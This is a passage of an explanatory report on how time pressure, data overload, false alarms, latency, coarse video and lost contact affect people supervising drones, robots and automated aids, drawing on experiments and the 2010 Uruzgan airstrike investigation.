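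In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and the increase in such copying was not statistically significant. People kept working fast after the timer was removed. A rush early in a shift might therefore affect a supervisor's decisions in the quiet period that follows, although five-minute blocks of puzzles are weak evidence for that.

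Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited how long people could look, which resembles a video feed that cuts out. Their 129 participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 17.7% of the pairs after two seconds and on 14.8% after ten. Final accuracy was nearly the same, at 77.6% and 79.8%, and well below the system's own 92.3%.

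When the system was wrong about a pair of faces, its verdict lowered people's accuracy by 44% if they had seen the faces for two seconds and by 31% if they had seen them for ten. That difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People also changed their minds more often after two seconds, but this may be only because they were wrong more often at first, and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right.

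Time pressure increased even experts' reliance on AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. The researchers scored reliance from 0, for keeping the original estimate, to 1, for adopting the AI's, so moving from 40% to 50% after the AI suggested 60% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. Experts did not abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often under time pressure, but when they did, their errors were larger than without a time limit. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

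The experiment closest to drone supervision had a similar result. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked people to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds instead of 25, people were worse at telling good advice from bad and reported a higher workload. A display that showed more of the system's reasoning improved their decisions overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. In the first table, the supervisor has 17 seconds left on the good link and 8 on the poor one after the trips, noticing and orienting, which is close to the times in this experiment.

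### Does hurry always increase reliance?

*Offloading Score (2026)*, a paper on measuring how much people rely on AI, says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases this reliance. But Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, and the studies support that description.

In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. They were right 83.7% of the time with five seconds per bag and 90.4% with ten, but those with less time did not rely more on the automated aid. The aid was right in only about 85% of cases, so people had little reason to follow it. In a later experiment on medical images, Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched less both when they were under time pressure and when they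 had an aid. Time pressure hurt performance less when people had the aid, but they still did worse than the aid alone.

In a 2009 simulation of missile-strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely less on the AI.

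Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer. A hurried person has less time to find reasons to reject whichever came first. In the puzzle experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation repeated poor suggestions 36% of the time without a timer and 44% with one. The rise was larger when the advice came first. A supervisor with a veto sees the machine's plan before she has formed a view, which is the less favourable order.

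More reliance can also improve performance. According to the abstract of *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it and did at least as well. This is a stronger argument for letting a reliable machine decide than for hurrying the person who checks it.

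Few studies have tested soldiers on decisions about force. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers in Brussels play drone operators deciding whether to attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 2% where it was clearly wrong, and in 60% where they had to weigh a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report no effect of time pressure on these rates. They do not report how often participants followed wrong advice, so the result is weak evidence about whether hurried officers would catch a machine's mistake.

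People did feel less responsible when they had less time or received AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds, and it was 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. These are small shifts in a simulation with no real victims.

### When experts can decide quickly

Most of these experiments gave novices unfamiliar tasks, and the psychologist Gary Klein has long argued that experts decide differently. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognized the fire as a familiar kind and so had an idea of what to expect and what to do. He imagined how the action would play out in that building and gave the order unless he saw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

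In the drift-diffusion model, this kind of expertise would mean a higher drift, because an expert gets more information from each glance. With a drift of 2 and the hurried threshold of 0.75, the error rate is 5% and the average decision takes 0.34 units. The unhurried novice is equally accurate but takes four times as long. If supervisors were experts in this sense, short veto windows would do much less harm.

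Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that feeling confident is no sign that either condition holds.

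In face matching, experience often fails to produce skill. Hua and colleagues review studies in which professionals who compared faces for work did no better than people who had never done it. Specially trained facial examiners do outperform novices, but even they were less accurate after looking for 2 seconds than after 30. Lack of feedback is a likely reason ordinary professionals do poorly, since an officer who lets an impostor through rarely hears about it.

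A drone supervisor may meet both conditions for routine detours. She approves many of them, similar roads and power lines recur, and she soon sees whether the drone got through. She is much less likely to meet them for rare faults, or against an adversary who changes tactics to mislead her. A veto also removes some of the feedback, because she usually can't find out whether the action she stopped would have done harm.

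Recognition also depends on cues that a poor link may remove. A fire commander at the scene can feel the heat and hear the building, whereas the supervisor sees a compressed picture that may be several seconds old. If the missing detail would distinguish a dangerous situation from a familiar one, an expert can settle on the wrong pattern as quickly as the right one.

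## Too many messages, images and alarms

A poor link can deprive a supervisor of detail she needs, but a good one can also cause trouble by carrying more than she can take in. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes a 25-year-old lieutenant at an American air base who watched ten overhead screens for 12 hours a day. He also followed up to 30 text chats while listening to a phone in one ear and a pilot over a headset in the other.

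### Why attention runs out

Multiple resource theory helps explain why his job was so hard. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens makes two divisions besides those between seeing and hearing and between spatial and verbal work. One separates perceiving and thinking from choosing and carrying out a response. The other separates focal vision, used for reading and fine detail, from ambient vision, used for movement and orientation.

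A simple version of the model predicts how much two tasks will interfere. Each task scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The total is the sum of the two scores plus one point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap, so it ranges from 0 to 8.

Suppose the drone supervisor is studying a difficult video (2 points) when an easy message arrives (1 point). If the message is typed, both tasks require perceiving and thinking, both use sight, and both use focal vision. These three overlaps add 3 points, for a total of 6. A spoken message overlaps with the video only in perceiving and thinking, which adds 1 point, for a total of 4. The lieutenant gained less from listening, because the phone, the headset and the chats all competed for his verbal capacity.

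Wickens reports that the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers in a simulator responded to hazards, although this was across only nine combinations of road and extra task. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. The model is useful for comparing two designs, but it does not give the score at which a person becomes overloaded or show which task they will neglect.

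Colcombe, in a dissertation supervised by Wickens, found that spoken and other audible alerts quickly drew people's attention to the new task but made them worse at the one they were already doing. After each switch, a supervisor has to remember where she was and check what has changed. If that takes five seconds and 120 messages arrive in an hour, she loses ten minutes an hour on top of reading time. She can avoid the lost time by refusing to switch, but she may stay with one problem while a worse one develops.

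People also cope by ignoring some sources of information. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once in a control room. The skilled operator seemed never to use more than four, and often used only one. This works well if he picks the right one. Michael Barnes, an army psychologist whom Shanker and Richtel interviewed, had seen the strategy fail in soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video. They often did not see targets right around them.

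### Why most alerts can be false

Designers often try to help supervisors by having software monitor the data and raise alerts. An alert is a hit if there is something to find and a false alarm if there isn't. A miss occurs when there is something to find but the software raises no alert. How far a supervisor can trust an alert depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which there is something to find.

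Suppose software examines 10,000 objects in video from the flooded valley. Of these, 100 (1%) are stranded people, and the rest are things like roofs, branches and floating bags. The software raises an alert for 95% of the people and 5% of the other objects, which gives 95 true alerts and 495 false ones. Only 16% of the 590 alerts are real. At 20 seconds each, the supervisor needs about 3.3 hours to check them all.

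In general,

share of alerts that are real = hit rate × base rate / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Alerts | Share that are real | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 590 | 16% | 3.3 hours |
| Hit rate of 100% | 595 | 17% | 3.3 hours |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 194 | 49% | 1.1 hours |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 105 | 91% | 35 minutes |
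| Base rate of 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 2.8 hours |

Even a perfect hit rate would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because the false alerts come from the 9,900 objects that are not people. With the same software, that share would be much lower in a valley with fewer people to find.

A supervisor without three hours to spare will look for a shortcut. In the first case, she could dismiss every alert unread and be right 84% of the time, but she would abandon all 95 people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, she could approve every alert unread and be right 91% of the time. Supervisors are therefore tempted to ignore alerts when most are false and to approve them unread when most are correct. Even when most are false, she may approve them all if sending a drone for a closer look takes one click, and the drones would then spend most of the day inspecting false alarms such as branches.

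Some people go further and switch the alerts off. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Sorkin, which found that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, including systems that warned of life-threatening events.

### False alarms compared with misses

A designer can usually trade false alarms for missed failures, or the reverse, by making the software more or less sensitive. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested which error does more harm to the user. Their 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40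 failures but gave no false alarms.

Students whose aid gave false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose aid missed failures and 0.82 seconds for those with no aid. They were also worse than both other groups at telling failures from normal readings, yet they still went along with 35% of the false alarms.

Theory had suggested that false alarms would make people slower to act on an alert but would not affect their trust that all was well when the aid was silent. That trust would have been justified here, since this aid never missed anything. Yet while it was silent, the students using it tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon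 and colleagues, supports this interpretation. In its simulated drone flights, people who got many false alarms looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

The student experiment exaggerates some features of real work. The gauge failed in half of the trials, and the aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of 80, so its users had good reason to look at the gauge early. Each group had only eight people. Misses and false alarms were also equally serious in the experiment, whereas in the flooded valley a false alarm wastes 20 seconds and a miss may lead to a death. A rescue service may rightly accept many false alarms, but it should expect them to make its supervisors respond more slowly.

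### Alarm floods and extra feedback

In control rooms, alerts can arrive faster than anyone can check them. Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. In an older study they review, only 7% of alarms led operators to act.

Their own experiment separated how fast messages arrive from how many of them matter, two things that usually change together. They asked 45 people to sort messages into four kinds of target alarm and a fifth category for everything else. Messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. In spare moments the participants compared rotated shapes. They detected targets less well with a message every second than at the two slower rates, and detection did not differ between those two. The share of targets made no significant difference.

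The tasks differed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the experiment on false alarms. Stanton's participants had to sort every message by matching it to a label, so they could not save effort by distrusting the alarms. The study also had only five people in each combination of rate and share, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its result for speed is more convincing. At 300 alarms a minute, operators would face five every second. A supervisor may face a similar rush when a broken link recovers and stored messages arrive together.

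More information can also help. In *Evaluating the impact of increased volume of data transmission on teleoperated vehicles* (2020), Pope, Roberts and colleagues at the University of Southampton had people bring a simulated remote vehicle to a target area. Participants could drive it by hand or let it drive itself. When they got more feedback from the sensors and more information about what the automation was doing, they had better situation awareness and intervened by hand more often. Pope and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the automation easier to understand and may allow more precise and timely interventions. This is plausible for one vehicle whose data all concern the current task. With ten vehicles, extra interventions in one would take time from the other nine, and the operator would have to divide attention among ten streams of feedback.

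### The Uruzgan airstrike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The military had mistaken the civilian passengers for Taliban fighters. US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) draws on the 2,000-page investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale, which includes a transcript of what the drone crew said.

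American special forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod at three in the morning and intercepted radio calls for Taliban fighters to gather. An aircraft then spotted vehicles a few miles to the north. A Predator crew in Nevada followed them for almost four hours. The crew had video from the drone, a radio link to the air controller beside the ground commander, and a text chat with video analysts in Florida. The analysts had no direct link to the controller, so he depended on the crew to tell him what the analysts saw.

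*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory published on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the exchanges. At 5:36 the analysts typed that they could see at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew disputed this among themselves, and the pilot told the controller about two "possible" children. When the controller later asked how old they were, the crew answered "early teens" without consulting the analysts, who then revised their count to one adolescent. Soon after seven, the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the soldiers, but the crew never passed this on.

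The request for air support also changed as it was passed along. The commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but their crews thought his troops were already in a fight. The drone crew did not tell the helicopter crews about any adolescents. The pilots later testified that if they had known, they would not have fired without clearance from their superiors.

Officers at a command post in Kandahar were watching the same video. A military lawyer there saw no sign of hostile intent, and the officers decided to have the vehicles stopped and searched. The commander didn't know this. The officers could reach him only by sending a chat message to the drone crew, who would radio the controller so that the commander would switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, he took new radio intercepts as evidence that the vehicles were helping to surround him, and he cleared the helicopters to attack.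 By one investigator's measurements, the vehicles were then 15 km from Khod, up from about 5.5 km when the aircraft first spotted them.

Accounts differ on how much of this was due to overload. Air Force and Army officials told Shanker and Richtel that it was an underlying cause, and that a crew handling dozens of chat and radio exchanges did not pay enough attention to reports of children. The official summary, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), blames inaccurate reporting by the crew and poorly functioning command posts, and does not mention overload. McHale also found that the crew had a "propensity/bias for kinetic operations", meaning the use of weapons, and played down evidence against an attack. The campaign group Drone Wars quotes these passages in *Drones and the 'propensity to kinetic action'* (2012). Holder argues that the crew were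 looking for facts that would make a strike permissible under the rules and never seriously considered that the passengers might not be insurgents.

The transcript fits bias better than overload. The crew read the messages about children aloud and disputed them, so they had not overlooked them. Nobody measured the crew's workload, however, and a heavy load may have made it harder to give up their first interpretation. The officer monitoring eight to ten operations overnight at the command post, who had been in the job for three weeks, may also have been overloaded. But McHale criticized him for watching passively, and he had not woken the senior officers who could have helped.

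More data can harm a decision even when nobody is overloaded. The crew took the passengers' prayers as a sign of the Taliban and the lack of visible weapons as a sign that the passengers had hidden them. Four hours of video gave the crew more to interpret as support for what they already believed. The analysts also made a mistake when they reported no women in a group that included some. If the crew had relayed every message faithfully, the commander would still have had a flawed picture, but he would have known that trained observers doubted the threat.

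### Can software filter the flood?

Many of these problems seem to call for software that fuses data from several sensors into one picture and shows the supervisor only what matters. For example, suppose each drone in the flooded valley carries a second sensor with the same error rates as the first, and the software raises an alert only if both detect a person. If their errors are independent, the hit rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The supervisor then gets about 115 alerts instead of 590, of which 78% are real, and she can check them all in 38 minutes.

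The number of people the software misses rises from five to about ten. She can recognize a false alarm by looking at it, but she gets no alert for a person the software misses. The students in the gauge experiment caught 95% of the failures their aid missed, but only because they could still see the gauge. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors make errors independently. If smoke or heavy rain causes errors in both sensors at once, requiring them to agree removes fewer false alarms.

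Experiments in control rooms give further reason for caution about filtering alarms. Stanton and colleagues review a 1989 test by Sanquist and Fujita of a display that cut the number of alarms by 80% and colour-coded the rest. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than operators with a conventional display. Sanquist and Fujita thought this might reflect better diagnosis, and because they changed both the number of alarms and the colour-coding, the filter may not be the cause. A 1985 study of another alarm filter also found no improvement in performance. Stanton and colleagues suggest that seemingly redundant alarms help operators keep track of the plant. These are old systems, and a modern filter may choose better, but it could still remove alarms that a person needs in a situation its designers did not foresee.

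People can filter information too. The Predator crew reduced a stream of chat to a few radio messages. This spared the commander a lot of reading, but he could not tell what they had left out.

Someone could check a filter by examining a sample of what it removes, but this is slow when the base rate is low. With two sensors, the software would discard about 9,885 objects, including the ten people it missed. A random 5% sample would take the supervisor about 2.7 hours to examine, roughly the time the filter had saved her, and would contain an average of 0.5 missed people. Testing the filter beforehand on video in which reviewers have already marked every person is more practical, although such a test is a poor guide if the next flood looks different from the video.

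## Delayed commands and poor video

Even when software chooses well what to show, the supervisor sees an image that is already old, and a low-bandwidth link also makes it coarse.

### From the camera to the screen and back

A camera records the scene, and a computer on the vehicle encodes each frame, compressing it to fit through the link. The network carries the data to the control station, where another computer decodes the frame and displays it. Engineers call the total one-way delay from camera to screen "glass-to-glass latency," after the glass in each. In the other direction, the control station reads the operator's steering or mouse input, the network carries the command to the vehicle, and the vehicle moves in response.

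The network may cause little of the total delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) drove a modified Kia remotely over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. Video took an average of 202 milliseconds (ms) to get from the camera to the screen, with a measurement error of about 50 ms. A command and the car's reply together took only 47 ms. The car's steering lagged the command by up to 750 ms, mostly because of the steering system.

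Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in both directions on a parked research car at the same university. The round trip took about 500 ms, and up to 60% of that was the delay between the remote steering wheel turning and the wheel in the car turning.

Published latency figures often cover different parts of this path. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) warns that network latency alone excludes delays from the camera, encoding and decoding. Time stamps in the video software also miss some of the delay. In *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a system for controlling robots through a headset, they start only when the camera delivers a finished frame and stop before the headset displays it. Readers can't tell how old the picture is from a company's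 latency figure unless they know where the measurement starts and stops.

A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres during a half-second round-trip delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the supervisor and her command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the drone, the drone is already 3 metres past the position she sees, and it flies another 4.5 metres before her command takes effect. A reaction time of 0.6 seconds would add 9 metres.

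### Unsteady steering and outdated decisions

Delay disrupts steering because the driver sees the effect of each correction too late. She turns the wheel, sees no change, and turns it further. By the time the video shows the turn, the car has turned too far, so she steers back and overshoots the other way. The usual remedy is to slow down, so that the car goes less far off course before the driver sees the error.

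A supervisor who only approves or refuses has no wheel to overcorrect, but her decision can rest on a scene that no longer exists. The relevant quantity is the age of her evidence when the machine acts:

age of evidence = latency to the screen + time from her last look to her command + latency back

For example, a ground robot might need its supervisor's approval to cross a road. Its camera sees 200 metres along the road, and cars approach at 25 metres per second, so if an image shows an empty road, the robot's crossing point will stay clear for at least eight seconds after the image was taken. The robot needs four seconds to cross. If the link has half a second of latency each way, the supervisor has three seconds to decide. If the latency is three seconds each way, only two seconds remain for the four-second crossing, so no approval based on that image is safe, however quickly or carefully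 the supervisor judges it.

The same three seconds would do little harm if the question were whether a fallen tree blocks the road, because the tree would still be there when the answer arrived.

### Move-and-wait

Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell ran one of the earliest experiments on delayed remote control in 1963. People in such experiments stop steering continuously and instead make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next one, a strategy called move-and-wait. Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) report in *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army, that people generally switch to this strategy when the round-trip latency exceeds about one second.

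The strategy keeps errors small but takes a lot of time. Sheridan and Ferrell found that movement times grew by far more than the delay itself, because people pay for the delay at every stop. Ferrell concluded that the completion time rises in proportion to the number of waits. As a rough formula,

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip latency

If a person needs 10 seconds to pick up a bar with a robot arm, and a latency of three seconds makes her stop eight times, the job takes 10 + 8 × 3 = 34 seconds. Precise work is delayed most because it needs the most checks. The strategy also requires that the machine can safely stand still between movements, which rules out fixed-wing aircraft and cars in moving traffic.

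Sheridan recommended supervisory control to work around the problem, along with displays that predict the machine's movement. If the operator can tell the arm to pick up the bar and its software makes the small corrections locally, she waits once instead of eight times, and the job takes about 13 seconds. The delay still matters if she gives the wrong goal, because she learns of her mistake late and her correction is also delayed. If the software fails partway through, she may also have to go back to moving and waiting, starting with the arm in a position she did not choose.

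### The Munich experiment

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports a simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich that varied delay and picture quality together. The analysis covered 25 people, recruited mostly at the university and 27.5 years old on average. Each drove once with each combination of added delay (100 or 300 ms) and video bitrate (500 or 2,000 kilobits per second). A fifth drive, the baseline, had no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits per second.

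The baseline drive already had a latency of about 413 ms, and the other drives had roughly 500 to 700 ms. The researchers call this glass-to-glass latency, but they timed it from the driver's steering input to the visible response, so it is a round-trip figure.

Driving changed little:

- **Speed:** The four degraded conditions did not differ significantly from one another. People drove significantly slower in the worst one (300 ms, 500 kilobits) than in the baseline. With 300 ms and the sharper video, their speed matched the baseline to within 2 km/h.
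- **Steering:** People reversed the direction of the wheel more often with the longer delay.
- **Crashes:** The estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 ms as with 100 ms, but the uncertainty ran from 0.69 to 7.55 times.
- **Eye movements:** Blinking and the length of each fixation (how long the eyes rest on one spot) showed no reliable change.

Rated workload changed more clearly, with people reporting significantly more mental demand and effort on the NASA-TLX in the worst condition than in the baseline. Ratings were stable across the conditions in between.

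Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put most weight on the heart. They report that heart rate rose with longer delay and with poorer video, and that the two together added less than the sum of their separate effects. They conclude that the body shows overload before people report it. But their published statistics do not fit this description. Adding up the effects in their results table gives these average heart rates, in beats per minute:

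| Added delay | 500 kilobits per second | 2,000 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 65.7 | 79.7 |
| 300 ms | 77.9 | 78.7 |

In these figures, heart rate was lowest with the poorer video and the shorter delay, and it rose with better video. Swapped video-quality labels could explain the effect of video, but not why the reported time between heartbeats grew with delay, when a faster heart rate should shorten it. The heart results therefore need checking before anyone uses them to build an overload alarm.

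The ratings are enough to show that people worked harder to keep driving at about the same speed, which is the kind of coping that Babaei and colleagues describe. Speed data alone would not have revealed this extra effort. A remote driver with one car can keep it up for a while, but a supervisor with four vehicles would have to divert effort from the other three. The steady average speed also doesn't show that the driving was safe, because the crash data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer crashes to seven times as many.

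An earlier simulator study with 28 participants, by Neumeier and colleagues in 2019, found clearer harm. A delay of about 300 ms made driving worse, and participants' confidence in remote driving fell during the study. The two results are compatible if much of the harm has already occurred when the delay reaches 300 ms, because every drive in Munich, including the baseline, had a longer delay than that.

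Swedish experiments suggest that drivers can tolerate more delay. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) draw on three simulator experiments in which 114 people drove through towns and countryside while children ran into the road and cars pulled out. They consider latency of up to 289 ms manageable after a short learning period. Of the 88 drivers who had not been told about the delay, only three mentioned one. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or an oversensitive steering wheel. The 88 adapted their driving about as much as the drivers who knew.

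In a fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track with round-trip latencies of 155, 295 and 495 ms. At 495 ms, most noticed that something had changed. A supervisor who doesn't realize that a slow link is causing her trouble has no reason to allow for it, and may blame the vehicle or herself.

### Coarse pictures and slow frames

People notice blur more easily than delay. In *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022) showed 34 people recorded street scenes, compressed to five quality levels, and asked them to brake when they saw a ball roll into the road. Average reaction time was 578 ms at the finest level, 607 ms at the middle one, 729 ms at the next and 939 ms at the coarsest, where one person missed a ball. Participants already rated the middle level as clearly worse, although their reactions had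 not slowed significantly.

The coarsest video thus added about 0.36 seconds to the reaction time, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels another 5.4 metres. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that the absolute times don't apply to driving because their participants were only watching. They also tested only one event, a rolling ball, which attracts attention by moving. Participants thought a stationary obstacle would be harder to spot.

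The Munich researchers advise treating delay and picture quality as largely independent, as they were in their simulator, where everything ran on one workstation and the researchers could set each at will. On a link with limited bandwidth, the two affect each other. If a camera produces 2,000 kilobits per second and the link carries 1,000, each second of video takes two seconds to send, so the picture falls another half second behind every second. To keep up, the system has to compress the video more or send fewer frames, which lowers picture quality.

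Lowering the frame rate leaves more data for each frame. At 500 kilobits per second, each frame gets 25 kilobits at 20 frames per second and 100 kilobits at five. The frames are sharper at five frames per second, but each stays on the screen for 200 ms, so the picture's average age is the glass-to-glass latency plus 100 ms.

The frame rate people need depends on the task. In the studies that Chen and colleagues review, remote handling of objects suffered at five or six frames per second and became almost impossible below three. Driving a ground vehicle was no worse at 7.5 frames per second than at 30. In another experiment with ground vehicles, two or four frames per second made people slower and raised their workload, but their ability to identify targets did not differ significantly between two and 16. A supervisor who has to decide whether an object is a person may therefore do better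 with a few sharp frames than with smooth, blurred video, though the low frame rate would make it harder for her to take over the steering.

Slow updates also affect people who only set goals. In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) asked 20 students to have simulated robots move objects to a target area. The students clicked on an object and a destination, and the robots worked out how to push it there. The screen refreshed either continuously or at intervals of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

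With intervals of one second or more, the students took significantly longer and reported more mental load than with a continuous picture. At half a second, neither difference was significant. The students gave about as many commands at every setting but left longer gaps between them, which Patel and colleagues liken to move-and-wait. They still waited to see what the robots had done, even though software did the steering.

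The students then worked in pairs. When one partner's screen refreshed every 0.25 seconds and the other's every 2.25, the partner with the slower screen reported more effort, less trust and a poorer grasp of what the robots were doing. The partners' understanding of each other's intentions did not differ significantly, probably because they could still talk normally. One of the 20 students preferred the slower screen because it left more time to think.

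### Why the limits differ

Jernberg and Andersson found no agreed limit on acceptable latency in the literature. Some researchers consider anything above 170 ms harmful, while others accept 300 ms for a skilled driver or 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving seems impossible above 700 ms. The older experiments that Chen and colleagues describe show a similar spread. Latency here means the round-trip delay from a person's input to the visible response.

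| Task | Latency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at targets | Raised from 8 to 225 ms | Movements took 64% longer and errors rose by 214% |
| Driving in a simulator | 170 ms | Significantly worse control |
| Inserting and extracting an object | Over 500 ms | Significantly slower |
| Following a target in three dimensions | Up to 1 second | No loss of performance |

Much of the spread comes from differences in speed and required precision. If a vehicle must stay within half a metre of where the driver believes it is, the tolerable delay is 0.5 metres divided by its speed, which is 33 ms at 15 metres per second and 333 ms at 1.5 metres per second. Testouri and colleagues judged their system, which had 202 ms of video latency, safe only below 20 km/h.

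Results also depend on what a study measures. If people slow down to avoid errors, completion times will show harm, but error counts may not. Some studies also report only the delay they added, not the delay their equipment already had. By that convention, the Munich baseline would count as zero delay.

For approvals, the tolerable delay depends mainly on how fast the scene changes. In the road-crossing example, a supervisor could tolerate a round-trip delay of several seconds if the camera showed a kilometre along the road, because if that stretch were empty, no vehicle could reach the crossing for 40 seconds.

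### When the delay keeps changing

People can learn to adapt to a constant delay. A driver who knows that the car responds half a second late can start each turn half a second early, but no single adjustment works if the delay jumps between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues cite a suggestion that a short, variable delay can do more harm than a longer, fixed one. In one experiment they review, people grasped and placed objects less well once the standard deviation of the latency exceeded 82 ms. They also report that people often oversteer or repeat commands when they can't predict the delay.

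Neumeier and colleagues, however, found that variable latency did not consistently make driving worse. This may be partly because a driver can compensate by going slowly enough for the longest delay. An operator placing an object precisely has less room to compensate this way, so the findings need not conflict.

When reply times vary, a supervisor can't tell whether a missing reply is late or lost. If replies always take two seconds, she knows after three that something has gone wrong, but if they take anywhere from one to ten, she has to choose between waiting the full ten and sending the command again. Repeating an order to advance ten metres may move the robot twenty. She can safely repeat an order to go to a marked point, but she still won't know whether the robot has received either message.

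### Steering is not approval

Most of this research measures how well people control a machine. This includes the Munich, Swedish and Neumeier driving studies, and Luck and colleagues' 2006 work on controlling real robots under communication latency. Supervisors of autonomous systems instead spend much of their time judging requests. Steering results are a poor guide to that work because they probably overstate the harm of a 300 ms delay, which hardly matters in a decision that takes twelve seconds, and don't measure the harm of outdated evidence.

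In a 2020 study by Georg and colleagues, as Hoffmann and colleagues describe it, people watched recorded drives at high or low video quality and judged, among other things, whether the car could safely continue. Video quality significantly affected that decision and their awareness of the situation, but their workload ratings changed only in scenes with strong contrasts. A workload questionnaire would therefore have been a poor way to detect the effect of bad video on their judgment. In the Munich study, by contrast, people felt strain that barely showed in their driving speed.

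Georg and colleagues varied picture quality but not latency. A comparable test of latency would measure how often people approve requests that were safe when the camera recorded the scene but unsafe by the time the approval arrived.

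## Interrupted contact and the backlog after it

A delayed or coarse display still updates as the machines move, but when contact is lost completely, it keeps showing the last state it received. The supervisor then has to rely on memory and guesswork until the link returns.

### How an outage unfolds

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor is at the entrance to a damaged mine while six robots search inside. Rock weakens radio signals, and at 10:00 she loses contact with all six. The robots go on searching and store their reports.

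Once contact is lost, a robot's last known position soon becomes unreliable. A robot that moves at up to 1 metre per second could be anywhere within 60 metres of that position after one minute, and within 600 metres after ten. On open ground, the area to search would be 100 times as large after ten minutes as after one. Tunnels limit where the robot can go, but every junction adds another route it could have taken.

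The supervisor can narrow down where each robot is if she knows what it was about to do. If a robot was going to search a side gallery and come back, it is probably in the gallery or on its way out. But her guess doesn't account for events that make a robot abandon its plan, such as a rockfall, and these are what she most needs to know about. In Endsley's terms, she has to keep projecting without perceiving anything new. Nothing on the screen corrects a wrong guess, so she may be treating it as fact by the time contact returns.

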